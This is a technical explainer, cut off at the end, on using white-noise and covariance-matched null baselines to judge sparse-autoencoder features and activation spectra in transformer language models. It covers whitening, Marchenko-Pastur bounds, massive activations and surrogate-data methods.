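# White-noise and covariance-matched baselines for judging learned features in transformer activations

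## Activations, learned features and the idea of a noise baseline

A noise baseline is the result an analysis gives on random input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, use such baselines to judge what an analysis has found in a real model. The models are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, from one layer of computation to the next. Much interpretability work looks for directions in the space of activations that stand for something a person can name, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog".

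Methods for finding directions in activations return them even when the data are random. Principal component analysis gives a set of axes for any cloud of points, and a program that fits a dictionary of 16,000 directions always returns that many. Their scores, such as how much of the data they reconstruct, rarely fall to zero on random input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis reported regions that responded to social emotions. The analysis lacked a correction for testing many regions at once, which is easy to add. The paper argues that interpretability also has harder cases, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same method finds in a randomised network.

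A score needs a baseline for comparison, and the simplest is white noise, which consists of random vectors with equal variance in every direction and, for a fair comparison, the same total variance as the data. Real activations are strongly correlated, and a few directions often account for much of their variance, so white noise differs from them in other ways besides the one a researcher usually wants to test.

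### The residual stream and its directions

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer as a stack of layers that share one running total. For each token the network keeps a vector of d numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector through a linear map, computes something from it, and adds the output back in. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes one block of the network in simplified form as

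r_new = r + attention(r) + MLP(r)

where r is the residual stream. The attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. At any depth the stream is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. The number d is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands.

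Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices that touch it to match, and get a network with the same behaviour but completely different coordinates. Nothing in the architecture therefore makes any single coordinate a natural unit of meaning, which is why researchers look for directions instead of labelling coordinates one by one. Training does leave some coordinates unusual, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) discuss in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. A feature direction is a unit vector v that someone proposes to stand for one property the model represents. The inner product v·x measures how far the activation x extends along v and serves as a reading of that property.

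### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, while a language model plausibly keeps track of far more than d properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks get round the limit by letting feature directions overlap, and named the strategy superposition. The cost is interference. If the activation is a sum of unit directions v₁, v₂, …, each scaled by the value f of its property, then reading along direction i gives

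vᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The sum is cross-talk from the other properties.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three properties stored in two dimensions. Each property has its own direction in a plane, and the directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has inner product −1/2. If only the first property is present, with value t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer exactly. If all three are present with value t, the three vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one where all three are absent. Superposition works when properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent on most inputs and few occur together.

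Overlap alone is easy to produce, because any collection of more than d directions in d dimensions has some, even if the directions are drawn at random. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition that also requires a single decoding procedure to recover the value of every feature to a stated accuracy. This requirement is hard to check in a trained network, because nobody knows the features in advance.

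### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for estimating those unknown directions. It is a small separate network, which researchers train to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their starting point, the encoder computes n numbers from an activation x, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation x̂:

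a = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_pre

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of a are the latents, and n is usually much larger than d; the largest SAE in that paper has 16 million latents. Each column of W_dec is a decoder direction, the vector that one latent adds to the reconstruction. These columns are the candidate feature directions. Shi and colleagues use the neutral word "latent" for the entries because it is an open question whether they match the model's own features.

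Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This leaves only the reconstruction error in the loss. To put errors on a common scale, they divide the reconstruction error by the error from always predicting the mean activation. The ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained, and subtracting it from one gives the explained variance.

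If all the latents could be active at once, their individual directions would be arbitrary, because one could rotate the code, rotate the decoder to compensate, and rebuild the data equally well. Zhao points out that when each example uses only a few latents, most rotations spoil the sparsity, so some directions suit the data better than others.

Good reconstruction with few active latents is, by itself, weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned meaningful features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly if its directions densely covered the space, yet be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". It would also reconstruct white noise perfectly.

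### Mean, covariance and principal components

Comparing activations with noise requires a description of how the activations are distributed. For activations x collected over many tokens, the mean μ is the centre of the distribution, and the d-by-d covariance matrix Σ is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the entry in row i and column j measures how much coordinates i and j vary together.

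The covariance matrix Σ gives the variance along any unit vector v as vᵀΣv. An eigenvector e of Σ satisfies Σe = λe, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along e. The eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another and are the principal components of the data. The first points along the direction of greatest variance, the second along the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. The eigenvalues make up the covariance spectrum, and their sum is the total variance.

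The variance along any other direction v is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with weights (v·eᵢ)². For a direction drawn uniformly at random, each weight averages 1/d, so the expected variance is the mean eigenvalue. Only a direction that puts extra weight on the leading principal components can have much more variance than this.

### White noise and whitening

In signal processing, white noise is a signal with equal power at every frequency. For activation vectors, the equivalent is equal variance in every direction, or isotropy, which means that all eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the same. This definition covers only directions in activation space, not whether neighbouring tokens have similar activations. The noise is usually also Gaussian, with each coordinate drawn independently from a normal distribution. Rotating Gaussian white noise doesn't change its distribution,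 so there is no reason to treat one direction in it as more meaningful than another.

Whitening is a linear map that gives real data the covariance of white noise. Write E for the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors and D for the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, so that Σ = E D Eᵀ. Then

z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ)

Subtracting μ centres the data, Eᵀ rotates it so that the principal components become the coordinate axes, and D^(−1/2) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The covariance of z is D^(−1/2) Eᵀ Σ E D^(−1/2), which equals the identity matrix. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) describes the same operation as turning an ellipsoid back into a sphere, and notes that it is part of interpretability methods for editing facts and erasing concepts. The formula works only if every eigenvalue is positive. It also magnifies directions that barely vary, so a coordinate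 with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 is multiplied by 100.

Four points in a plane illustrate the effect. Their mean is zero, their variance is 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, and their coordinates are uncorrelated, so whitening only divides the horizontal coordinate by 3.

| Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (3, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (−3, 1) | (−1, 1) |
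| (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Whitening has turned a long rectangle into a square. It also changes the angles between directions. The horizontal (1, 0) and the diagonal (1, 1) start 45 degrees apart, but whitening sends them to (1/3, 0) and (1/3, 1), which are about 72 degrees apart. The diagonal and the vertical (0, 1) also start 45 degrees apart and end up about 18 degrees apart. The angle between two feature directions therefore means little unless we know how the data are spread around them.

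This calculation treats a direction as something a layer adds to the stream, like a decoder direction. A direction that a layer reads along has to stretch where the data shrink, so that the reading stays the same. As reading directions, the horizontal and the diagonal become (3, 0) and (3, 1), which are 18 degrees apart. The cosine of that angle, 0.95, equals the correlation between the two readings over the four points, which the raw cosine of 0.71 understates.

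Turning the rectangle by 45 degrees gives each coordinate a variance of 5 and the two a correlation of 0.8, but leaves the shape and the eigenvalues of 9 and 1 unchanged. Standardising, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, would leave the correlation at 0.8, whereas whitening would remove it. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) sets out this difference and shows that whitening is not unique, since any rotation of whitened data is still white. The common alternative to the formula above, ZCA whitening, rotates the result back by E so that the new coordinates stay as close as possible to the old ones. The choice does not affect the angles just calculated, because rotations preserve angles.

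### Nulls, and five meanings of "structure"

A null is an artificial data set, dictionary or network that keeps chosen properties of the original and randomises the rest. The researcher runs the same analysis on the original and on many random draws of the null, then counts how often the null scores at least as high. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the smallest possible p-value with B draws is 1/(B + 1), so 20 draws are enough to get below 0.05. A high score is evidence only against the explanation that the null represents. If the null randomises many properties at once, the comparison can't show which of them caused the difference.

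"Structure" beyond noise in activations may mean unequal variance across directions, correlated coordinates, sparse non-Gaussian components, something produced by training, or something the model uses. Isotropic Gaussian noise has none of these. In the four-point example, noise with the same total variance would have variance 5 in every direction, so any one direction would carry half of the total. The horizontal direction carries 90 percent, which is well above the white-noise baseline but shows only that the rectangle is wider than it is tall.

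The covariance matrix describes both unequal variance and correlation, and the turned rectangle shows how easily one can be mistaken for the other when the coordinates are arbitrary. Its eigenvalues and eigenvectors provide a more useful separation. The eigenvalues measure how unequal the variances are, regardless of the cloud's orientation, while the eigenvectors identify which combinations of coordinates vary together. A null can keep the eigenvalues and randomize the eigenvectors, or keep both.

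An SAE is supposed to find sparse non-Gaussian components, which the covariance cannot reveal. The four whitened points have exactly the covariance of white noise, yet they lie at the corners of a square, whereas Gaussian noise would form a round cloud. Kurtosis is one measure of such departures from a Gaussian. It is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian, and larger values indicate heavy tails. If a property is present with probability p, takes the values +1 and −1 equally often when present, and is 0 otherwise, its variance and average fourth power are both p, so its kurtosis is 1/p. A property that appears on one token in a hundred therefore has a kurtosis of 100.

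Structure in activations can come from the text as well as from training. A few words are very common, and many tend to occur with particular other words. Even a network with random weights preserves some of these patterns in its activations, so attributing a pattern to training requires comparing the trained network with an untrained one.

Training can produce a pattern in the activations that plays no part in the model's output. A probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations, can detect a property that the network encodes but never uses. Shi and colleagues distinguish six strengths of claim about a feature. The weakest is that the feature is statistically present in the activations, and the strongest is that an account of it predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. They stress that evidence for one claim does not automatically support another. To support a claim that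 the model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activation along the feature's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

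## Measuring how far activations are from white noise

The covariance eigenvalues of white noise are all equal, so researchers can measure how far activations are from white noise by how unequal their eigenvalues are. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but for some models, leaving out one token per text lowers the headline figure from 97 percent to 3 percent. Even white noise has unequal eigenvalues in a finite sample, so researchers also need to compare the measured spectrum with what white noise would give at the same sample size.

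### The measurement, step by step

**Collecting tokens.** Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, run the same held-out text through every model they compare, so differences between spectra cannot come from the text. They stack the activations from every token position in one layer into a matrix with N rows, one per token, and d columns. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report the most detailed measurements on public models. They used Wikipedia passages cut to 128 tokens and usually read the residual stream after the middle layer. They excluded padding, the filler tokens that make all texts in a batch the same length.

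In many models, the activation vector for the first token of a text has a far larger norm than the vectors for other tokens. These first-token vectors alone can account for most of the variance, so it is useful to measure the spectrum both with and without them.

Without centring (subtracting the mean), the largest eigenvalue may only reflect how far the whole cloud lies from the origin. For Gaussian data, centring is equivalent to losing only one sample (Fleig, 2026, *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*). It does not always remove a dominant direction. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component of the centred activations still had a cosine of 0.949 with the mean.

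**Estimating the covariance.** The estimate follows the definition of Σ, but uses the sample mean in place of μ and divides by N − 1 instead of N. Delisle and Tan compute its eigenvalues in double precision, which is sensible when one eigenvalue is thousands of times larger than the rest.

**Plotting and summarising the spectrum.** Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … that add up to one. A plot of share against rank, with both axes logarithmic, shows the whole spectrum. The PC1 share is p₁, which would be 1/d for perfectly white data, or 0.13 percent in 768 dimensions. The participation ratio is

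PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

It equals d when all eigenvalues are equal, k when k of them are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 when a single direction holds all the variance.

A large PC1 share fixes the participation ratio almost by itself. Suppose p₁ is 0.97 in 768 dimensions and the other 767 axes share the remaining 0.03 perfectly equally. Then

PR = 1 / (0.97² + 0.03²/767) ≈ 1.06.

The participation ratio is almost at its minimum, even though the data have 767 axes of perfectly white noise. The exponential of the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ has the same weakness, giving 1.40 for the same data. Recomputing the participation ratio without the first component fixes this and gives 767 in this example.

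### The spread of eigenvalues in finite samples of white noise

Suppose the activations really were white, with variance σ² in every direction, and we had N independent samples in d dimensions. The sample would by chance vary more along some directions than others, and the eigenvectors pick out exactly those directions. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the resulting spread. Write γ for d/N. As d and N grow together, the eigenvalues fill the range between

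λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)²

with density √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²λ). If there are fewer samples than dimensions, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, as *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) sets out. The noise need not be Gaussian. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) states the conditions: the entries of the data matrix are independent, follow the same distribution with mean zero, and have a finite fourth moment.

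Under this law the average squared eigenvalue is σ⁴(1 + γ), so the participation ratio of white noise is about d/(1 + γ). For d = 768 the law gives:

| Samples N | Smallest eigenvalue ÷ σ² | Largest eigenvalue ÷ σ² | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0 | 4.00 | 384 |
| 7,680 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 698 |
| 50,000 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 756 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 768 |

With as many samples as dimensions, white noise has a top eigenvalue four times the average and appears to use only half its dimensions. With 50,000 samples, an eigenvalue twice the average is far larger than white noise would produce.

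Three things complicate the comparison. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so the effective number of samples is smaller than N and the true range is wider than the formula gives. The average eigenvalue is also a poor estimate of σ² when one direction dominates. At a PC1 share of 0.97, the variances along the other axes average 3 percent of the overall mean, so all of them could fall below the lower edge even if those axes were perfectly white among themselves. Estimating σ² without the dominant component fixes this. The test can also miss small departures from white noise. An axis produces no visible outlier if its true variance is less than 1 + √γ times the noise variance, so at 50,000 samples an excess of up to 12 percent can go undetected.

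An eigenvalue above the upper edge is evidence against equal variance. It doesn't show that the direction is relevant to a task, because a first token whose activation has an unusually large norm creates an outlier regardless of relevance. A feature can also lie inside the range. The law therefore doesn't support the interpretation in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026), which treats outliers as structured, task-relevant directions and everything inside the range as noise.

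The reading is easier to defend for weight matrices, whose entries are independent random numbers before training. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama with the law and found the largest departures in the query matrices, which help determine where attention goes. The weight directions outside the predicted range tended to line up with eigenvectors of the activation covariance, while those inside it mostly did not. Activations, however, depart from the law even before training. In untrained copies of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured PC1 shares between 3.7 and 5.0 percent, whereas the upper edge for their sample of 65,705 tokens is about 0.16 percent.

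### Why many independent features look white

In the superposition picture, each activation is a sum x = Σ aᵢfᵢ of fixed unit directions fᵢ in random amounts aᵢ. Its covariance is

Σ = Σᵢ Σⱼ cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) fᵢfⱼᵀ.

If the amounts are independent, every term with i ≠ j vanishes, which leaves

Σ = Σᵢ var(aᵢ) fᵢfᵢᵀ.

This has the same form as a sample covariance matrix, with feature directions in place of samples. If the n directions are random and the variances are equal, the Marchenko–Pastur law applies again with γ = d/n, and the eigenvalues form one compact band with no outliers. For 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, γ is 1/32, so the eigenvalues lie between about 0.68 and 1.38 times their mean and the participation ratio is about 745. Fleig derives the spectrum of sums of this kind and checks it in simulations with 0.05 to 40 features per dimension.

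Such data have nearly white covariance even though they consist entirely of features. If each feature has variance 1, the average eigenvalue is 32, and the variance along each feature's direction is about 33, with 1 coming from the feature itself and 32 from its overlap with the others. This 3 percent excess is far too small to identify the direction from the spectrum.

Sparsity is easier to detect in the fourth moment. Suppose an average of 64 of the 24,576 features are active per token, and each is positive as often as it is negative. The kurtosis is then about 3.4 along a feature direction and 3.05 along a random one, compared with 3 for Gaussian noise.

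### What breaks the picture

The derivation assumed equal variances, independent amounts and random directions. Real features probably violate all three assumptions.

If the variances are unequal, the strongest features produce outlier eigenvalues, separate from the bulk. Fleig lets the variance of the m-th strongest feature fall as m^(−α). With 300 features, 400 dimensions and 800 samples, the theory gives no outliers at α = 0, eight at α = 1 and seventeen at α = 2. Weaker features merge into the bulk, so only the top of the hierarchy is visible in the spectrum. When there are many features and α is above 1, the strongest has a fraction 1/(1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + …) of the total variance, which is 38 percent at α = 1.5 and 61 percent at α = 2. A PC1 share of 97 percent would need α above 5, and the strongest feature would then have over 32 times the variance of the next, so a hierarchy of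 ordinary features is unlikely to explain such a share.

The cross terms return when features occur together. If 1,000 of the same 24,576 features, each with variance 1, have pairwise correlations of 0.1, their shared variation adds a single direction with variance of about 100, compared with an average eigenvalue of 32. Correlations that are hard to notice in any one pair therefore produce an obvious outlier eigenvalue.

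Clustered directions have a similar effect even when the features are independent. The share of total variance along a unit vector c is the average of (fᵢ·c)² over the features, weighted by their variances. For random directions this average is 1/d. If every feature has a cosine of 0.3 with some common direction, that direction holds 9 percent of the variance.

### Massive activations

Massive activations produce a PC1 share near one, whereas none of the effects above plausibly could. They are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, at a few tokens, usually including the first. They are closely tied to attention sinks, which are tokens with little content that receive most of a head's attention when no other token has information useful to that head.

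Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that a single token with a very large activation can make one direction dominate. If its squared length is M and the squared lengths of all other tokens in the sequence add up to R, the leading direction of the uncentred activations holds at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. In the models they studied, the first token grew to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual length, which makes this bound almost one.

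The argument still holds after centring. If a fraction ε of tokens lies at a distance B from the rest along one direction, it adds ε(1 − ε)B² to the variance in that direction. If one token in 77 lies at 50 times the typical spread of the others, the added variance is about 32 times the rest of the variance combined, and PC1's share is 97 percent.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause directly by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama-3-8B. That token then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy of the spectrum stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In some models, such as Pythia-410M, massive activations build up in several stages, and the concentration disappeared only when they removed every stage.

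### PC1 shares in real models

The table gives Delisle and Tan's measurements at the middle layer. The participation ratio is an upper bound set by the PC1 share. The last column comes from a smaller sample of about 10,000 tokens per model.

| Model | Width d | PC1 share | Highest possible participation ratio | PC1 share without first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.70 | 2.04 | not reported |
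| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.96 | 1.09 | not reported |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.04 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.997 |

In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2, almost all of the concentration comes from the first position. The remaining activations are still far from white noise, since a share of 3 percent in 4,096 dimensions is over 100 times the white-noise value. Dropping the first position barely changes the concentration in the Pythia models or in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it stays at 99.7 percent, because these models also have massive activations at other positions.

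The effect of dropping the first position depends on how the tokenizer prepares the text. Llama's tokenizer normally adds a special start token. Without that token, the PC1 share was 98 percent, and dropping the first position lowered it only to 91 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, the share fell to 15 percent once Delisle and Tan removed both the first position and the tokenizer's special tokens.

Filtering tokens by the length of their activation vectors removes the extreme ones without guessing where they are. In a related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, discarding the 0.8 percent of tokens whose activation vectors were more than five times the median length cut PC1's share of the variance at layer 7 from 99.7 percent to 2.9 percent.

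PC1's share of the variance also depends on context length. In Pythia-160M, it was 88 percent with contexts of 128 tokens, 67 percent with 512 and 33 percent with 2,049. The ratio of PC1 variance to all other variance fell from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.5, roughly a factor of four each time the context grew fourfold. We would expect this if each context contains a fixed number of extreme tokens, which longer contexts dilute. Published PC1 shares are therefore comparable only if the text was sampled in the same way.

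The share also changes with depth. In Pythia-160M it was 5 percent at the embedding, 21 percent after the second layer, 59 percent after the third and about 93 percent over the next four. It fell to 45 percent by the second-to-last layer, rose to 64 percent after the last, and was 6 percent after the final normalisation. Measurements taken only at the output would miss the concentration in the middle layers, which distorts the scores of SAEs on those layers.

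### Power-law spectra

After the largest eigenvalues, the spectrum falls off gradually, roughly following a power law in which the j-th eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−α). This is a straight line on the logarithmic plot. Liu, Paquette and Sous, in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* (2025), found exponents below 1 that rose gradually across layers and during fine-tuning. If a power law held over all 768 dimensions, the participation ratio would be about 160 at α = 0.7, 32 at α = 1 and 13 at α = 1.2. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025), which fits power laws to activations inside the feed-forward layers, reports that when α exceeds about 1.2, fewer than a tenth of the directions hold 80 percent of the variance.

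The fitted exponent depends on the range of ranks used in the fit. *Spectral Lens* uses ranks 100 to 200 for 12-layer models and higher ranks for deeper ones, to avoid the leading eigenvalues. Models that reached the same loss with different batch sizes had visibly different spectra, so performance does not determine the spectrum. Models with flatter tails early in training tended to need fewer tokens to reach the target loss, with a mean rank correlation of 0.97 within each family of 12-layer models. The 2025 paper by the same authors had linked larger exponents (steeper spectra) to better generalisation. The two results need not conflict, since a spectrum can be flat early in training and steeper later, but together they rule out any simple rule that whiter activations are better or worse.

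In several models, the effective number of dimensions both rises and falls during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), followed OLMo and Pythia models using the last token of each of 15,000 texts, which excludes the first position. The entropy-based effective number of dimensions collapsed during the initial warm-up, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. Fine-tuning on example answers or human preferences increased this number, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks reduced it.

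A power-law spectrum is weak evidence of learning, because word frequencies in text already roughly follow a power law. If each token contributes a roughly independent direction, the covariance formula above gives that direction a variance close to the token's frequency. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives this result for the embedding layer, assuming that token frequencies follow a power law. Paquette and Xiao (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, show that when the input to a layer with random weights has a power-law spectrum, the output can have one too. For Gaussian inputs with an exponent above 1, the later part of the output spectrum has the same exponent, apart from logarithmic factors.

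### Disputed causes of anisotropy

Researchers disagree about why transformer activations are anisotropic, partly because they use the term differently. In much of the older literature, it means that activations lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated tokens have high cosine similarity. A large mean vector alone can cause this, and centring removes it. Unequal covariance eigenvalues remain after centring and may need a different explanation.

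Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, review the main proposed causes of anisotropy, including the use of one matrix for both input and output embeddings, the way gradients push rare tokens, the self-attention mechanism, and the geometry of syntax. They propose that training preferentially amplifies a few directions along which the representations already vary. They extracted low-dimensional subspaces from activations at several stages of training and found that gradients were more concentrated there than in control subspaces of the same dimension. This result is consistent with a feedback process, but it does not show what first selected those directions.

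Several of these accounts involve skewed word frequencies. Li and colleagues reproduced their three phases in a small linear model only under two conditions, both of which hold for language models: some classes were much more common than others, and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes.

The optimiser is another possible cause. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) argues that Adam, the standard training algorithm, makes embeddings anisotropic because it rescales updates using a running average of squared gradients, and proposes a modified version that reduces the effect. Elhage and colleagues had earlier suspected that Adam causes a different effect, the concentration of outliers in particular coordinates. They ruled out layer normalisation as the cause and found strong evidence against limited numerical precision. When they trained models with a random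 rotation between the residual stream and the layers, the outliers no longer lined up with the stream's coordinates, and the models performed just as well. A rotation leaves every eigenvalue of the covariance unchanged, so explaining why outliers line up with coordinates does not by itself explain a high PC1 share.

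## Choosing and building the null

Transformer activations are so far from white that almost any statistic differs between them and white noise. A stricter null keeps some known properties of the data, so those properties cannot explain a difference. Physicists developed this approach for irregular time series.

### Surrogate data

A chaotic system can produce measurements that look random even though they follow a rule with few variables. Researchers looked for such systems by estimating the dimension of a time series and took a low value as a sign of chaos. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) warned in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* that autocorrelated noise, in which each measurement resembles the ones before it, can also give a low value.

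They therefore generated surrogates, artificial series with the same power spectrum as the data but otherwise random. They took the Fourier transform of the data, randomised the phases and transformed back. If the surrogates give the same low dimension as the data, autocorrelation is enough to explain it.

Theiler and colleagues report the result in "sigmas". This is the difference between the statistic on the data and its mean over the surrogates, divided by its standard deviation over the surrogates. Three sigmas correspond to a p-value of about 0.003 if the statistic is roughly Gaussian. Ranking the data among the surrogates avoids that assumption but requires more surrogates. Theiler and colleagues also caution that anyone who tries many statistics will probably find one that is significant by chance.

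Nulls can be arranged in a hierarchy by how much of the data's structure they keep. For a time series, the simplest is independent Gaussian noise. Shuffling the measurements keeps their distribution but removes any dependence on time. Randomising the Fourier phases keeps the power spectrum, and therefore the autocorrelation. For activations, the covariance matrix takes the place of the power spectrum, so the corresponding null keeps the covariance.

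### Isotropic and covariance-matched noise

In the recipes below, μ and Σ = E D Eᵀ are the sample mean and covariance of N activations, and ε is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The isotropic null draws each artificial activation as

z = μ + √(tr Σ / d) ε

where tr Σ is the total variance. It keeps only the mean, the total variance and the size of the data set. Beating it shows that the data are not a round Gaussian cloud, and unequal eigenvalues are enough for that.

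The covariance-matched null draws

z = μ + E D^(1/2) ε

which has covariance E D Eᵀ = Σ. It keeps every principal component and its variance, and it destroys clusters, heavy tails, sparse components and all other non-Gaussian structure. Beating it shows that the mean and covariance are not enough to explain the result.

Many distributions share a given mean and covariance. The reason to choose the Gaussian is that it has the highest entropy of them all, so it adds the least structure of its own. The proof is short. Let g be the Gaussian density and p any other density with the same mean and covariance. The logarithm of g is a quadratic function of x, so its average is the same under p as under g. Writing h for entropy, this gives

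0 ≤ ∫ p log(p/g) = h(g) − h(p)

with equality only if p = g. Schreiber and Schmitz (1999), in *Surrogate time series*, state the corresponding hypothesis for time series: the mean, the variance and the autocovariance exhaust all the structure in the data.

### Rotated spectra and permuted coordinates

The rotated-spectrum null keeps the eigenvalues but points the principal components in random directions:

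z = μ + V D^(1/2) ε

Here V is a random rotation, drawn by filling a d-by-d matrix with independent normal samples, computing its QR decomposition, and flipping the signs of the columns of Q so that the diagonal of R is positive. The PC1 share and the participation ratio stay the same apart from sampling error.

Rotating a cloud about its mean doesn't change the distances between its points, so a statistic that uses only those distances can't distinguish the rotated-spectrum null from the covariance-matched one. The rotated-spectrum null is useful when something else stays fixed while the cloud rotates, such as a set of feature directions or a weight matrix. Beating it shows that the principal components line up with that fixed object better than chance. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) applies the same randomisation to a covariance matrix that it uses to align concepts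 across languages. If a method works equally well with random eigenvectors, its benefit comes from the eigenvalues and not from the particular directions.

The coordinate-permuted null is built without a Gaussian, by independently shuffling each column of an activation matrix that has one row per token. This preserves each coordinate's exact distribution, including any heavy tails, but removes all dependence between coordinates. Beating this null shows only that the coordinates depend on one another in some way, which could be correlation alone.

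Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, used permuted data as a baseline for participation ratios at the token where four chat models decide whether to refuse a request. The ratios were between about 9 and 15, from at most 240 texts per model. With 240 texts, the participation ratio cannot exceed 239 however wide the model is, so comparing the ratio with the model's width d would exaggerate the concentration. The permuted data have the same limit, and the real ratios were still only 4 to 8 percent of the permuted ones.

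The result of permuting depends on the coordinates. In the four-point rectangle from the first section, the coordinates are uncorrelated, so permuting keeps the elongated shape on average. After a 45-degree turn, both coordinates have the same variance, and permuting removes the elongation. Rotating the data onto the principal components, permuting those columns and rotating back avoids this dependence. This version keeps the covariance, up to sampling error, and the exact distribution along each principal component.

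Quigley (2026) explains in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry* that the covariance-matched null and the ordinary permuted null complement each other. If a statistic beats the covariance-matched null but not the permuted one, the distributions of single coordinates are enough to explain it. If it beats the permuted null but not the covariance-matched one, it reflects the covariance. If it beats both, neither property alone explains it, but the two combined still might.

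### Shuffling the text

The nulls so far start from a finished set of vectors, so they can't show where a pattern came from. To test whether it depends on which words occur together, a researcher can shuffle the words of the training text and train a new model with the same settings. This keeps the word frequencies, the architecture and the training procedure, but destroys the contexts. If the original model shows a pattern and models trained on shuffled text don't, the pattern depends on context. For a large language model, training on each shuffled copy takes as much compute as the original training run.

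Shuffling without retraining tests for structure in the order of the vectors. In *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026) replaced each word of a text with a fixed vector and then shuffled the vectors. This preserves the mean, the covariance and the distribution along every direction, so only statistics that depend on order can change. In 28 texts, they measured how unevenly extreme values were spaced along each of the first 20 principal components. The spacing was more uneven in the original than in the shuffled text in every case.

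This preservation is exact only if each word has the same vector everywhere. A transformer's activations depend on context, so running shuffled text through a trained model changes them. The result depends on what was shuffled. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (Montemurro and Degli Esposti, 2025) compares shuffling at different levels. Shuffling characters destroys the words, while shuffling words keeps their frequencies but destroys grammar. Shuffling whole sentences keeps the grammar within each one but removes the continuity between sentences.

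### When matching the covariance is the same as whitening

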